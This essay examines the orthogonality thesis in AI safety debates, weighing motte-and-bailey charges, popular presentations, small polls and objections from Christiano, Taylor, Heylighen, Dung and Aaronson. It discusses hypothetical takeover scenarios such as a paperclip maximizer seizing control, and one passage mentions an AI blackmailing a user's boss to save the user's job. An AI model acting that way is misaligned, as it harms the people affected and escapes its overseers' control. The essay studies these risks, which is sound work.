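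Yudkowsky and his co-editors write that the thesis doesn't concern what researchers will want to build. Disclaimers like this can't settle the charge, because an honest writer would make them and so would someone retreating to the motte. The charge depends on the reasons he gives when he goes back to predicting disaster. To Caplan he cited rockets, space probes and cryptography, and in the book he and Soares make a claim about training. To support the charge, a critic would need a case in which someone doubted those reasons and he replied with the orthogonality thesis. Neither Cooper's post nor Belrose's criticism contains one, and the commenter who thought the Caplan list was an example hadn't seen the second half of the letter.

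## Do popular presentations make the slide, and what do audiences hear?

Many people learn about the orthogonality thesis from a video, a popular book or a beginners' web page, and never read Bostrom, Armstrong or Yudkowsky on it. In a later edit to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper listed three prominent sources in effective altruism where the thesis seemed to be confused with the independence claim. These were a comment by the AI safety video maker Robert Miles, a sentence in a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, and a phrase in a research paper about emergency food. Cooper also criticises one of Miles's videos.

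### Miles and the stamp collector

Miles made the video to answer viewers who objected to his earlier description of the trouble an extremely powerful AI might cause if its only goal was to collect stamps. Some said a machine with that goal would be too stupid to count as intelligent. Others thought a superintelligence would be better at moral reasoning than people are, so there was nothing to worry about.

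Miles replies with David Hume's point that facts about how the world is don't by themselves imply anything about how it ought to be. "It's snowing" doesn't imply that you ought to put on a coat unless you also want to stay warm. Miles defines intelligence as skill at answering "is" questions, such as what would happen if you took a certain action. A means can be stupid, like looking for a pogo stick to reach a distant town, but he thinks a final goal can't be, because there is nothing further to judge it by. The stamp collector could understand human ethics perfectly and use that knowledge only to get stamps by manipulating people.

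So far, Miles is defending the possibility claim against people who denied it. At the end, he says it is possible to create a powerful intelligence that will pursue any goal you can specify. He then adds that knowing an agent's level of intelligence "doesn't tell you anything about its goals". That is the independence claim, and nothing in the video supports it. Hume's distinction concerns what follows logically, and two things can be correlated even if neither implies the other. For example, if a woman spent years training as a vet, it doesn't logically follow that she wants animals to be well, but most people would think it likely.

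The video therefore does slide from possibility to independence, but not to likelihood. Miles says that if people create a superintelligence and it decides to kill them, "it just means we screwed up", and he doesn't estimate how likely that is. The video meets condition (a) of the working test, but Miles isn't retreating from a bolder claim. His viewers had challenged the possibility claim, so it was the right one to defend.

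Cooper says that Miles treats belief in an unspecified relationship between intelligence and goals as a "mistake" that one can correct simply by stating Hume's point. This is a fair criticism of the last line, but for most of the video Miles is addressing the mistaken belief that a clever machine must have sensible or moral goals, and Hume's point is relevant to that.

### A tiny target

Miles's comment, as Cooper quotes it, is closer to the likelihood claim. Unless there is a specific reason to think developers will be sampling from "an extremely tiny section of an enormously broad space", he asks, "why should we believe we will hit the target?" The quoted sentence doesn't mention intelligence, though Cooper takes it as an explicit statement of the independence claim. Someone who thought cleverer AIs were somewhat more likely to be kind could ask the same question. Miles is arguing about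 who has the burden of proof, and his argument depends on a uniform prior over goals.

What developers want is an obvious candidate for the specific reason he asks for. Letterboxes take up a tiny part of any street, but letters usually end up in them because postal workers put them there. A pessimist could answer that AI developers, unlike postal workers, can't identify their target, or that training tends to produce goals they didn't intend. Either might be true, but both are claims about developers and training, and neither depends on how many goals are possible.

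Two commenters on *Orthogonality is expensive*, an online post about the thesis, described different ways people go beyond the possibility claim. The first had seen people use the thesis to predict that a "dumb" AI with a silly goal will keep that goal when it becomes hyper-intelligent. The second, who didn't necessarily endorse the pessimists' view, understood it to be that the AI starts with a useful goal, which changes slightly as the AI becomes more intelligent. On this view, goals compatible with human life are "a tiny thread" winding through a vast space, so even a slight change could be disastrous.

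The second version is better than a random draw because it includes a starting point and something that moves the goal away from it. But the danger then depends on how far the goal moves compared with the width of the range of safe goals. A small enough shift leaves the goal within that range, even if safe goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals.

### "Essentially arbitrary"

The research paper, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), compares spending on AI safety with spending on foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, which could keep people alive if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. They introduce AI by writing that "the goals of the intelligence are essentially arbitrary" and that it could pursue them with great power, which implies "a potentially serious risk". According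 to Cooper, they cite Bostrom's 2012 paper for the claim that the goals are arbitrary.

In the abstract of that paper, Bostrom writes only that almost any degree of intelligence "could be combined with" almost any goal. Armstrong's abstract uses nearly the same phrase as Denkenberger and colleagues, but he writes that agents with "essentially arbitrary goals can exist". Changing "can exist" to "are" turns a claim about possible agents into one about the AI that people will build. The version with "are" most naturally reads as the independence claim, and a reader who takes "arbitrary" to mean "random" will hear a stronger claim. The passage gives a separate reason to expect AI to become powerful, since an AI able to do every human task could also program better AIs, but it gives no separate reason to expect the AI's goals to be arbitrary.

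Little in the paper depends on the phrase, which appears in a short background passage. For their calculations, the researchers adapted an earlier model of AI risk. They also had no obvious motive to exaggerate the danger. Their two models gave between 86% and 99% confidence that funding resilient foods would do more good than funding AI safety, and a higher estimate of AI risk would have weakened that result. The phrase seems much more likely to be a loose paraphrase of Bostrom than a motte-and-bailey.

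### "Almost certainly"

In chapter 4 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book about the moral importance of the long-term future, MacAskill describes the scenario most closely associated with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a single AI designs better and better versions of itself until its abilities far exceed those of all humanity combined. He then writes, "Almost certainly, its aims would not be the same as humanity's aims."

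This is a claim about what is likely, and the lines Cooper quotes contain no argument for it. Its strength depends on what "not the same" means. Hardly any government, company or person has exactly the same aims as humanity, if humanity has common aims at all, and few of them threaten its survival. Taken literally, the sentence is very probably true and not especially frightening. But readers have just read that this AI is more powerful than everyone else put together, so they will naturally take the sentence to mean that its aims would be dangerous, which is the likelihood claim.

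Shackel would recognise the ambiguity, because the literal reading would be an easy motte to defend. A critic who accused MacAskill of using it that way would need to show that he retreated to the literal reading when challenged, and Cooper doesn't suggest that he did.

Cooper couldn't remember whether Bostrom had made the claim himself or MacAskill had read it into the book. The closest passage in *Superintelligence* is probably Bostrom's warning about an AI that only calculates pi. MacAskill's wording is more confident than Bostrom's "may" and omits the condition that developers make no special effort. But it also describes a much less extreme outcome, since an AI's aims can differ from humanity's without being nearly as narrow as calculating pi.

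### Introductions that mark the limit

Some introductions are more careful. *What is the orthogonality thesis?*, an entry on the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, is the clearest. According to the entry, the thesis alone means that a superintelligence could be misaligned, but not that misalignment is likely or that alignment is hard. People invoke the thesis to counter the idea that an AI will automatically converge on human morality as it gets smarter, however its developers designed it.

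A footnote applies the same limit to the tractability claim, which is also not a prediction about which systems people will try to build. It adds that people have sometimes misunderstood the thesis to mean that a real-world AI project is "equally likely to end up with any set of goals". This is useful evidence that the misreading exists, because it comes from people explaining the thesis, not critics attacking it. But someone who reads only the main text will miss the correction.

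Arbital's entry, which LessWrong also uses as an introduction, is similarly careful.

Other introductions are mixed. One guide to Bostrom's 2012 paper for general readers calls intelligence and motivation "independent phenomena" just before giving his definition. Its author then asks readers who believe that kindness increases with intelligence to consider why this "does not matter for the orthogonality thesis". That is correct, since the possibility claim could be true even if most brilliant agents were kind, but intelligence and motivation would not then be "independent". The author later describes power-seeking as "the default" for intelligent agents. Instrumental convergence gives some reason to expect this of an agent with a fixed goal like counting sand, but a beginner could easily read it as a forecast about whatever AI companies build.

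### Cooper's polls

Cooper posted two small polls on how people understood the thesis. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents chose "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" as what it implies about intelligence and final goals. Someone then pointed out that respondents might have taken "no relationship" to mean that neither strictly implies the other, which is close to the possibility claim. Cooper posted a reworded version, and 10 of 13 respondents picked options that described theoretical possibility. But someone had commented early on that "no statistical relationship" was clearly false, which presumably discouraged people from choosing it.

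Both samples are tiny, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between them. In the first poll, 14 of 16 people chose independence, compared with at most 3 of 13 in the second. If both groups had held the same views and answered the same question, a gap that large would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The wording and the comment probably caused much of the difference, so the average of the two results shouldn't be treated as the share of people who are confused. Cooper's best guess is that 20–80% of effective altruists who know the thesis take it to be the independence claim, which is little more specific than saying that the misreading is fairly common.

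In the polls, Cooper also asked only what the thesis implies. People can misremember a definition without drawing any conclusion from it about real AI. Byrnes noted that neither poll mentioned that humans will be trying to make AI safe, which he considers the key reason knowledgeable optimists are optimistic. Since he accepts something like independence in the abstract, he could have sided with the 14 in the first poll without expecting a real AI's goal to be random. He suspected that most people would give different answers about "intelligence" in the abstract and about algorithms that programmers will actually create. Cooper's polls didn't test this, but Byrnes said that someone could.

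### What readers report

Some readers of Cooper's post described how they had understood the thesis. One was the commenter who had taken it for the main reason to worry about AI. Another, who had talked to Cooper beforehand, had never believed that, but had also never separated the claim that no known law relates intelligence to motivation from the claim that the two are almost uncorrelated. This reader would have settled on the first claim if asked to think about it, but the second had been "rattling around" in the background because the word "orthogonal" brought vectors to mind. That supports Cooper's complaint about the name, since the word suggested the bolder claim to this reader without anyone arguing for it.

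A third commenter, then new to effective altruism, had made this mistake in a first forum post before Cooper's post appeared. The commenter argued that if the orthogonality thesis is false, advanced AI will be a blessing, and that if it is true, AI's goals will by default conflict with ours and humanity will very probably fall. Neither conclusion follows. The thesis might be false only because a few categories of goal are impossible, which would leave many dangerous goals possible. If it is true, developers might still succeed in building the AI they want. The commenter later called Cooper's post "the successful shot" at the topic and edited the old post to direct readers to it.

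Other readers had understood the thesis correctly. One remembered it as an answer to the argument that smarter people tend to be nicer, so a superintelligence would be "super nice". This reader worried about AI mostly because of instrumental convergence and the chance that many different developers will build advanced systems, since even if a thousand of them turned out well, the next might not. Which version of the orthogonality thesis was true made little difference to that worry.

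These accounts show that some people misunderstood the thesis, but not how many, because the commenters were self-selected. They are also not evidence of bad faith. A reader may have picked up the independence claim from the word "orthogonal", a careless sentence or another confused reader, so the misreading isn't evidence of how a speaker would respond to a challenge. The newcomer who stated the inference openly in a post, for instance, was making a mistake in reasoning, not retreating to a weaker claim. Evidence about readers is even less useful for a charge against a group, because the people who misread a claim and the people who made it may not share a doctrine.

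Byrnes doubted that this mistake was common, because he didn't know where people would have got the idea. He listed what well-known advocates say. Stuart Russell, Brian Christian and Bostrom discuss instrumental convergence, Goodhart's law (roughly, that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it), or both. Ajeya Cotra discusses inner misalignment, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its developers were training it to have. Toby Ord uses the "second species argument", that humans could lose control to smarter machines much as gorillas lost it to humans. Miles covers most of these topics somewhere in his work.

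This is good evidence that the case for worry doesn't rest on orthogonality alone, but weaker evidence about what people hear. Cooper had already told Byrnes that the post was about non-experts and made no claims about what experts think. Few non-experts will have read or watched everything on Byrnes's list. Someone who has seen only Miles's video on orthogonality will have heard that you can't infer anything about a system's goals from its intelligence, and may never have seen his videos explaining what could go wrong in training.

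## Is the defended claim really trivial?

A motte, in Shackel's sense, is a claim that is dull but almost impossible to refute. Critics of the orthogonality thesis assume that its defenders retreat to a claim of this kind. Belrose calls the thesis trivially true on some definitions, and in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* Cooper describes the motte as an "a priori theoretical possibility".

How trivial the possibility claim is depends on what counts as a goal. In the comments on Arbital, Geraschenko asked about agents with circular preferences, such as one that prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. A trader could charge this agent a penny for each swap indefinitely. Defenders of the thesis had told Geraschenko that such preferences don't count as goals. He replied that if "goal" means whatever a powerful agent can have, the thesis is a tautology. If it means anything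 that nobody has ruled out yet, he thought the thesis was probably false, because other restrictions were likely to turn up. A vast space of minds may have gaps, just as none of the many whole numbers splits into primes in two different ways. Yudkowsky answered that the arguments that depend on orthogonality still work without circular preferences, since a friendly agent and a paperclip maximizer should both still be possible.

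The possibility claim therefore has some content when applied to paperclips, but few people in this debate deny it. The tractability claim is much easier to doubt.

### Wanting paperclips and being paid for them

Yudkowsky and his co-editors explain the tractability claim with a story about aliens who pay people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People wouldn't find this job especially puzzling. They would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for plans that produced more. They would still take time to harvest food, because they couldn't make paperclips if they starved.

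An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has the same two tasks. According to the tractability claim, the agent can do them at least as well as the people the aliens pay, without being twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself.

Some goals are hopeless for any agent. The editors' example is to make the SHA512 hash of a digital description of the universe equal zero as often as possible. SHA512 is a function that turns any data into a string of 512 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find data that produces a chosen string. An agent would fail at this goal whether it wanted the goal itself or was paid any amount to pursue it. This is consistent with the claim, which is only that wanting something adds no difficulty of its own.

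The claim could be false. Suppose any mind clever enough to run the world's steel industry would notice that paperclips are pointless and lose interest in them. To prevent this, a designer would have to stop it from having certain thoughts, which would make it worse at planning. Humans paid to make paperclips wouldn't have this handicap, because they know why they are making them. A fairly intelligent paperclip maximizer could still exist, but the paid humans would outperform it. The editors would count it against the thesis if an agent had special trouble ensuring that it kept pursuing paperclips, or designing a successor that would, rather than excluding such problems by definition.

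Some of their best evidence comes from mathematical descriptions of idealised agents, which leave the goal blank for the designer to fill in. The catch is the computing power. As of early 2017, the latest descriptions of agents that could reason about themselves needed time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. For a size of 10, that would be something like

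> 2<sup>2<sup>10</sup></sup> = 2<sup>1024</sup> steps,

a number with 309 digits. The editors argue that a sceptic has to believe researchers could make such an agent practical if its goal was to protect sapient life, but not if its goal was paperclips. That does sound arbitrary. But these descriptions weren't practical for either goal, so the argument relies on nobody knowing of a relevant difference.

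Even if the tractability claim is true, it still doesn't tell us which goals are likely.

### Christiano and the 99%

Arbital readers could vote on the probability of a claim, and Christiano was surprised by how confident they were in the orthogonality thesis. He called a probability of 99% "clearly crazy" if the thesis meant that agents with any goal could be arbitrarily efficient. Yudkowsky said he would count the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically advanced. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap shrinks to zero as agents become more sophisticated. But even with a 50% standard, he would only call the thesis "very likely". He thought the idealised agents were the only robust argument for it, and that they showed nothing about efficiency.

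He suggested several ways in which the thesis might fail. Processes inside a powerful agent might spread themselves instead of serving its goal, as cancer cells do in a body, and suppressing them would take constant effort. An agent with simple values might save some of that effort by letting its character drift. Useful algorithms might also be best at optimising what an agent senses directly, such as a reward signal, so that an agent with goals in the outside world would have to use a fixed share of its resources to redirect them. Or a goal might have to shape even an agent's routine behaviour, so that complicated goals would take more resources to pursue than simple ones.

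Human values are complicated and largely about the outside world, so they could be at a disadvantage in all of these cases. Christiano thought this was much more likely to happen to human values than to the goal of making paperclips, and wrote that "most plausible failures of orthogonality are bad news, perhaps very bad news". Someone who is relieved that the thesis may be false is probably assuming that its failure would favour kindness.

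Christiano didn't think a small loss of efficiency would be a catastrophe. In his rough model, two projects race to take over the world, and the productivity of each varies randomly by about a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time.

### Scarce data and specialised agents

When Belrose objected that training data for some goals is scarce, the commenter who debated her distinguished how competently an AI pursues a goal from whether it tries to. This distinction doesn't defend Arbital's strong form, which is about competence. The strong form is the claim that the agent can be at least as good at making paperclips as people paid to make them.

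A better reply is to distinguish the data an AI needs to make paperclips well from the data that would make it want paperclips for their own sake. It would need the same data about wire and factories if it made paperclips only because a customer had asked, and the tractability claim already allows for the difficulty of getting that data. Data of the second kind may well be scarce, but training on human writing is only one way to build an agent. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned from a simulated environment without any human examples, as another commenter pointed out to Belrose.

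Belrose's objection is a stronger argument against a further claim, which the Arbital editors call "value loadability": that there is at least one feasible method by which people could give an advanced AI any goal they chose. If training on human data is the only feasible method and it strongly favours some goals, value loadability is false. In an unfinished part of the entry, the editors note that some goals might in practice be much harder to build and test than others.

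In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge criticises the assumption that an AI keeps its goal in a separate part that someone could replace. Some systems do work this way, using a model of the world to predict what each plan would lead to and a separate reward function to rank the results. If a developer replaces the reward function, the same planner can serve a new goal. But planning from scratch at each step takes an enormous amount of computation, so developers often train a system to choose actions directly from what it observes. This takes much less computation but makes the system less flexible. A system trained for one reward may behave terribly under another, and it may never have learned facts that mattered only for other goals.

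Millidge concludes that complete separation is one end of a trade-off, and that people shouldn't expect it by default or treat it as an ideal. He seems right, but the tractability claim doesn't require a swappable goal. A greyhound and a sheepdog are both good at what they do, though neither could do the other's job. Similarly, developers could build an efficient system for each of two goals even if they couldn't convert either one to the other's goal. A single system that could serve both goals would take more resources.

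### Taylor's oblique minds

Jessica Taylor rejects both the tractability claim and the opposite view, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. In her view, minds don't divide neatly into goals that stay fixed and beliefs that converge. Some parts of a mind, which she calls oblique, change as it gets smarter but don't converge on anything.

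Taylor takes the tractability claim to imply that, for any combination of intelligence and goal,

> length of the agent's code ≈ length of the code for its intelligence + length of the code for its goal + a constant.

She argues that this fails when a goal can reuse machinery the mind already has. For instance, a mind that works by comparing mathematical structures with the world could specify a goal about such structures in relatively little code. Taylor adds that the length of an agent's code would affect how likely the agent is. In the standard theory behind this remark, each extra bit halves a program's probability. If reuse saved 10 bits, that combination of mind and goal would be 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) times as likely as the equation predicts.

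This is the closest the tractability claim comes to a claim about likelihood. If the equation held exactly and programs appeared with these probabilities, intelligence and goals would be independent, because each would contribute a separate factor to the probability. But developers don't choose programs at random according to their length. Even if they did, short goals would be common, and people would still have to find out how many of them were dangerous.

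Taylor's equation is also stricter than the Arbital editors need. They say that pursuing a goal requires no *extra* complication, which puts an upper limit on the length of the code. That limit can still hold for every goal if some goals need less code.

Taylor's argument about changing concepts is a bigger threat. An agent has to describe its goal in terms of what it thinks the world contains, and it revises that picture as it learns. Someone who believes a house has four rooms, then discovers that it has seven and that they connect differently, may not know how to follow an old instruction to paint "the back room". A paperclip maximizer would likewise have to work out what counts as a paperclip once its physics no longer included everyday objects. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to carry an old goal over to a new picture of the world. If keeping a goal through such changes is especially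 hard, that is the kind of difficulty the Arbital editors agreed to count. But the paid humans would also have to work out what counts as a paperclip, unless they could ask the aliens, so some of the difficulty belongs to the goal itself.

A commenter thought that at least the weak form of the thesis still held despite Taylor's arguments, provided that the goal was coherent and its concepts closely matched reality. Taylor agreed that something like a paperclip maximizer seems possible. She also thinks it is impossible to align a superintelligence with the values people already have.

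### Would competition favour intelligence itself?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* uses the same problem to predict which AI systems would win a competition. A paperclip maximizer would have to keep translating between advanced physics and the everyday idea of a bent piece of wire, and resist useful changes to its motives, all while defending itself against rivals without these burdens. The author, lumpenspace, therefore expects systems that value intelligence for its own sake to do better. Unlike shells or claws, intelligence is useful in every environment, so lumpenspace thinks selection would turn it from a means into an end. Humans are a partial precedent, because their urge to explore the next valley has grown into a desire to map the radiation left over from the early universe.

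Lumpenspace accepts that a paperclip maximizer could do science and gather computing power without valuing them for their own sake, so the argument depends on how much its fixed goal would handicap it and how long the competition would last. A 5% handicap hardly matters in Christiano's single race. But if a system started level with its rival and fell 5% further behind in each round of growth, it would be about half the rival's size after 14 rounds. Lumpenspace doesn't estimate the handicap and admits that an AI with a stupid goal might only need to win once, but replies that even an unchallenged winner would have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats that it couldn't fully model. That would give it a reason to stay intelligent, but it could do so for the sake of paperclips.

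Selection might not favour intelligence. One commenter pointed out that ants are very successful, and suggested that huge numbers of simple AI agents that copied themselves quickly might beat very clever ones. Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future. Another commenter objected to the essay's suggestion that a reflective AI would abandon its goal once it discovered that the goal was an accident of training. The commenter still cared about their own values, despite knowing that these were an accident of evolution.

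The commenter who asked who holds the view the essay attacks also said that of course competition makes some goals more likely than others. They understood even the strong form as a claim about what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build in a universe without competitors. Lumpenspace replied that the strong thesis says intelligence and goals are orthogonal, and added, "that is what I am disputing". This reply relies on the name of the thesis and ignores the essay's own definition. However, at least one commenter elsewhere had seen people argue for the view the essay attacks.

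### An "absolute separation"?

In an academic paper from August 2026, the critic disputes an even stronger claim. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, takes the orthogonality thesis to assume "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values. He argues that no intelligent agent could work that way in the real world. An agent can't consider everything, so it needs some sense of what is relevant, and its values provide much of that sense. Without them it would face far too many possibilities. In a game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are about

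> 30<sup>60</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>

sequences of moves to consider.

The tractability claim doesn't require an agent to consider them all. Chess programs pursue only winning, and they beat the best human players while examining a tiny fraction of the possible games. Heylighen thinks open-ended problems are different because the shortcuts that work in chess don't carry over to them. He argues that large language models cope by absorbing countless human values from the text they learn from, and that forcing them to maximize one thing would make them less intelligent. But the people working for the aliens would also have only one thing to maximize, and they would use what they knew about factories and customers to decide what was worth thinking about. An agent that wanted paperclips could use the same knowledge, including knowledge of what humans value, without sharing those values.

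Heylighen's discussion of language models is mostly about what they will do, which bears on the likelihood claim. He says that if someone asked such a model to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, the probability that it would propose human flesh as a raw material is zero, because nothing in its training makes the idea plausible. This is a reason to doubt the likelihood claim, but "zero" is too strong, since Heylighen himself warns that an AI trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. His argument also doesn't show that a paperclip maximizer is impossible, even if nobody could turn a language model into one.

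### A second motte-and-bailey?

Defenders could commit a different motte-and-bailey by asserting the tractability claim and retreating to bare possibility when challenged. This would not be the switch that Cooper and Belrose describe, because neither claim is about what AI systems will probably want. Arbital's editors meet condition (a) of the working test, because they call both claims forms of the orthogonality thesis. But they openly label one weak and the other strong, and they rank their arguments by how strong a form each one supports.

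Yudkowsky did concede a little to Christiano. He moved from saying the agent would be "at least that good", which implies that wanting paperclips for their own sake costs it no efficiency, to saying it would be 95% as efficient, which allows for some loss. But the 95% claim is still much stronger than the claim that such an agent could exist, and he defended it in the exchange without retreating to the weaker claim.

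The commenter who debated Belrose came closer to a motte-and-bailey. He had called the strong form "pretty obvious". When she answered that it was obviously false, he said he might be interpreting it as "something weaker and more handwavy" than she was. He retreated under challenge, as condition (c) requires, but he did so openly, agreed that with current technology some goals can be harder to make an AI pursue competently, and let the matter drop.

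The commenter who asked who held the view in the 2026 essay first quoted Arbital's statement that the thesis "just asserts that the space of possible designs contains AIs that make paperclips". Another reader pointed out that this was only the weak form, which the essay accepts. The commenter then admitted to not knowing whether the strong form was true, and gave the hard case of an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. That goal takes only a few words to state, but an agent might find it very hard to conquer the universe without ever noticing that 2 × 2 = 4.

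## What work does the modest claim do?

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis mainly reply to the motte-and-bailey charge by saying that the thesis only removes one reason for feeling safe. Few of them think it shows that AI is dangerous. In the comments on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Byrnes called it "one little ingredient" of the case for working on AI safety. Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, said it helps to counter the "common naive intuition" that a sufficiently intelligent AI will be benevolent by default. He thought Yudkowsky put it first in his list for Caplan "to prime the pump", by showing that ordinary intuitions about clever people are no guide to AI.

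A claim can matter in this way without being evidence of danger. If a woman learns that her house isn't fireproof, she has no new reason to think she left the stove on. But if she never checked the stove because she believed the house couldn't burn, she should start checking.

### Two propositions about policy

The editors of Arbital say that the reason to talk about orthogonality is that it is a key premise in two propositions that matter for policy:

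1. It is possible to build a nice AI.
2. It is possible to fail when trying to build a nice AI, and an AI that comes out wrong will not automatically decide to be nice instead.

The first proposition is good news because it conflicts with the view that every AI will end up caring only about its own survival, whatever its developers do. If that view were true, alignment research would be pointless, and the only safe policy would be not to build advanced AI. The second conflicts with the view that an AI built to make paperclips would think about its goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life, in which case alignment research would be unnecessary. Together, the two propositions imply that what developers do can affect the outcome, which is a reason to care how well they do it but not to expect them to fail.

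The editors support the second proposition by arguing, as Häggström does, that an agent will judge a change of goal by the goal it already has. Their example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he opposes murder now and can foresee that the pill would lead him to commit it.

Neither proposition follows from the possibility claim alone. A nice AI might be possible even if no human team could find the design. And even if some highly intelligent agent could have a terrible goal and keep it, an AI that a company gives a bad goal by mistake might not keep that goal. The word "automatically" is important because the machine might correct its developers' mistake, but they can't count on it.

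### How much should the claim move anyone?

An invented example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that superintelligence is necessarily benign, for instance because any mind that clever would have to discover morality and follow it. If that is false, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the first superintelligence will be misaligned. Her overall probability of misalignment is

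> 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, or 14%.

She then reads Bostrom and accepts the possibility claim. She can no longer believe that superintelligence is necessarily benign, so the 30% drops to zero and her overall probability rises to 20%. For readers who start with other views about necessary benevolence but share her 20%, the effect is different:

| Probability that superintelligence is necessarily benign | Overall probability of misalignment before accepting the claim | Afterwards |
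| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 30% | 14% | 20% |
| 90% | 2% | 20% |

Accepting the claim raises the last reader's estimate tenfold and leaves the first reader's unchanged. It can raise an estimate to 20% but no further, and the 20% needs other support, such as evidence about how training works. If that figure had been 0.1% for the reader in the example, accepting the claim would have raised her estimate only from 0.07% to 0.1%.

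People who already worry about AI tend to be near the top of the table. A commenter on Cooper's post listed "miracles" that might let humanity avoid the problem. One was that a true morality exists, it suits humans, and the AI discovers it. The commenter gave the whole list a combined probability of no more than 10%, and several items had nothing to do with orthogonality.

### Does anyone hold the view it rules out?

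Someone replied to Colbourn that nobody would have thought it logically impossible for an AI to be misaligned, because that is "clearly a crazy view". The objector considered it almost trivial to show that misalignment is possible and couldn't see why Yudkowsky had presented this to Caplan as important. Caplan had agreed straight away that AIs aren't automatically nice. If everyone agreed as readily as he did, everyone would be in the top row of the table and the possibility claim would have no effect.

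But intelligent people, including Yudkowsky, have held something close to the view that the orthogonality thesis rules out. In an exchange with Bostrom 14 years before Bostrom named the thesis, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that if something really was the moral thing to do, we could rely on superintelligences (his "Post-Singularity Entities") "to be bound by the same reasoning". He also said that if morality didn't bind them, "we have a REAL problem". Bostrom answered that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", since some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. In a later essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky described his earlier view that superintelligence would be moral as a mistake.

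The young Yudkowsky didn't say that a wicked superintelligence was a contradiction in terms, and he didn't need to. Someone can describe such a mind without contradiction and still feel safe because she thinks it could never actually run. The objector is right that bare logical possibility is nearly trivial, and it wouldn't have answered Yudkowsky in 1998. An answer would have had to give a reason to think that such a mind could exist and work.

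Colbourn himself gave the objector a different answer. He said that many people expect alignment to happen "by default". They imagine muddling through, talking the AI into being good, or simply switching it off. The possibility claim bears only on the hope of talking the AI into being good, because it contradicts the assumption that any clever machine must be open to moral persuasion. Whether people could switch the machine off depends on what it can do and what safeguards they have. Someone can also accept the possibility claim and still expect developers to muddle through.

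### Could moral truth compel a superintelligence?

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* examines a philosophical argument for necessary benevolence that is more serious than the intuition that clever people are nice. Dung credits the argument to Häggström. Its premises are that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism). Together they imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. A supporter might add that a mind able to find the deepest truths in mathematics would hardly overlook that suffering is bad.

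The main premises have substantial support among specialists. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. If the two answers were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists (0.65 × 0.41) would favour both. The true figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Even so, a view that follows from premises with this much support is not obviously crazy.

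Bostrom's 2012 paper relied partly on Hume's theory that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom wrote that this would support the orthogonality thesis by "undercutting one possible objection to it", that a sufficiently intelligent agent might acquire beliefs that necessarily motivate it. Cooper objects that Hume's theory is far from settled, and that many people think their own intelligence has led them to their moral beliefs.

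Dung's reply works even if moral judgements necessarily motivate. Consider a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics but feels no inclination to behave well. A strict internalist will say that she doesn't sincerely judge that she ought to behave well and is only using the words, but usually won't deny that such a professor could exist. Similarly, suppose a superintelligence says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strict internalism implies only that it wasn't making a genuine moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting". Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

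This seems like a good answer to the argument from internalism. A moral realist could still insist that a fully rational mind would respond to moral reasons, but "fully rational" would then mean more than skill at prediction and planning. The realist would have to show that any machine good enough at planning to be dangerous must also be rational in this richer sense.

Dung also points out that the orthogonality thesis may be stronger than the case for worry requires. The reassurance fails if a superintelligence could have *some* morally bad goal. The gaps Geraschenko expected in the space of possible goals wouldn't matter here, as long as at least one dangerous goal remained.

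### Necessarily benign and probably benign

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson accepts the possibility claim but is neither reassured nor alarmed by it, because his disagreement with the pessimists is about what he calls the "practically-relevant version" of the orthogonality thesis, the only version he rejects. He considers a paperclip maximizer that has mastered human moral philosophy but never uses it to question its goal, and writes, "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial." He jokes that he believes at most in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He compares the paperclip maximizer to a person with an IQ of 180 who has mastered science and literature but now cares mostly about heroin. He says such people exist, but that something has usually caused their intelligence and goals to diverge that far.

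In a 2025 comment on his blog, Aaronson explained the thesis, as applied to humans, as the belief that having a PhD doesn't make you any less likely to become a Nazi. This is the independence claim, and describing a brilliant paperclip maximizer would not answer him, because he had already granted that such a machine is possible.

His evidence against the independence claim is mixed. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, for example by contributing to the abolition of slavery. That is plausible, but most people have some sympathy for others before they go to school, and education may only extend it, whereas an AI might have none to extend. He also calls the Second World War a "civilization-scale test" of orthogonality and thinks the more moral side won partly because it attracted more thoughtful people, but that side included Stalin's Soviet Union.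 He makes a better point about ChatGPT, which doesn't seem to have one overriding goal. If future AIs have several goals, or goals that can change, the paperclip maximizer may be a poor guide to them.

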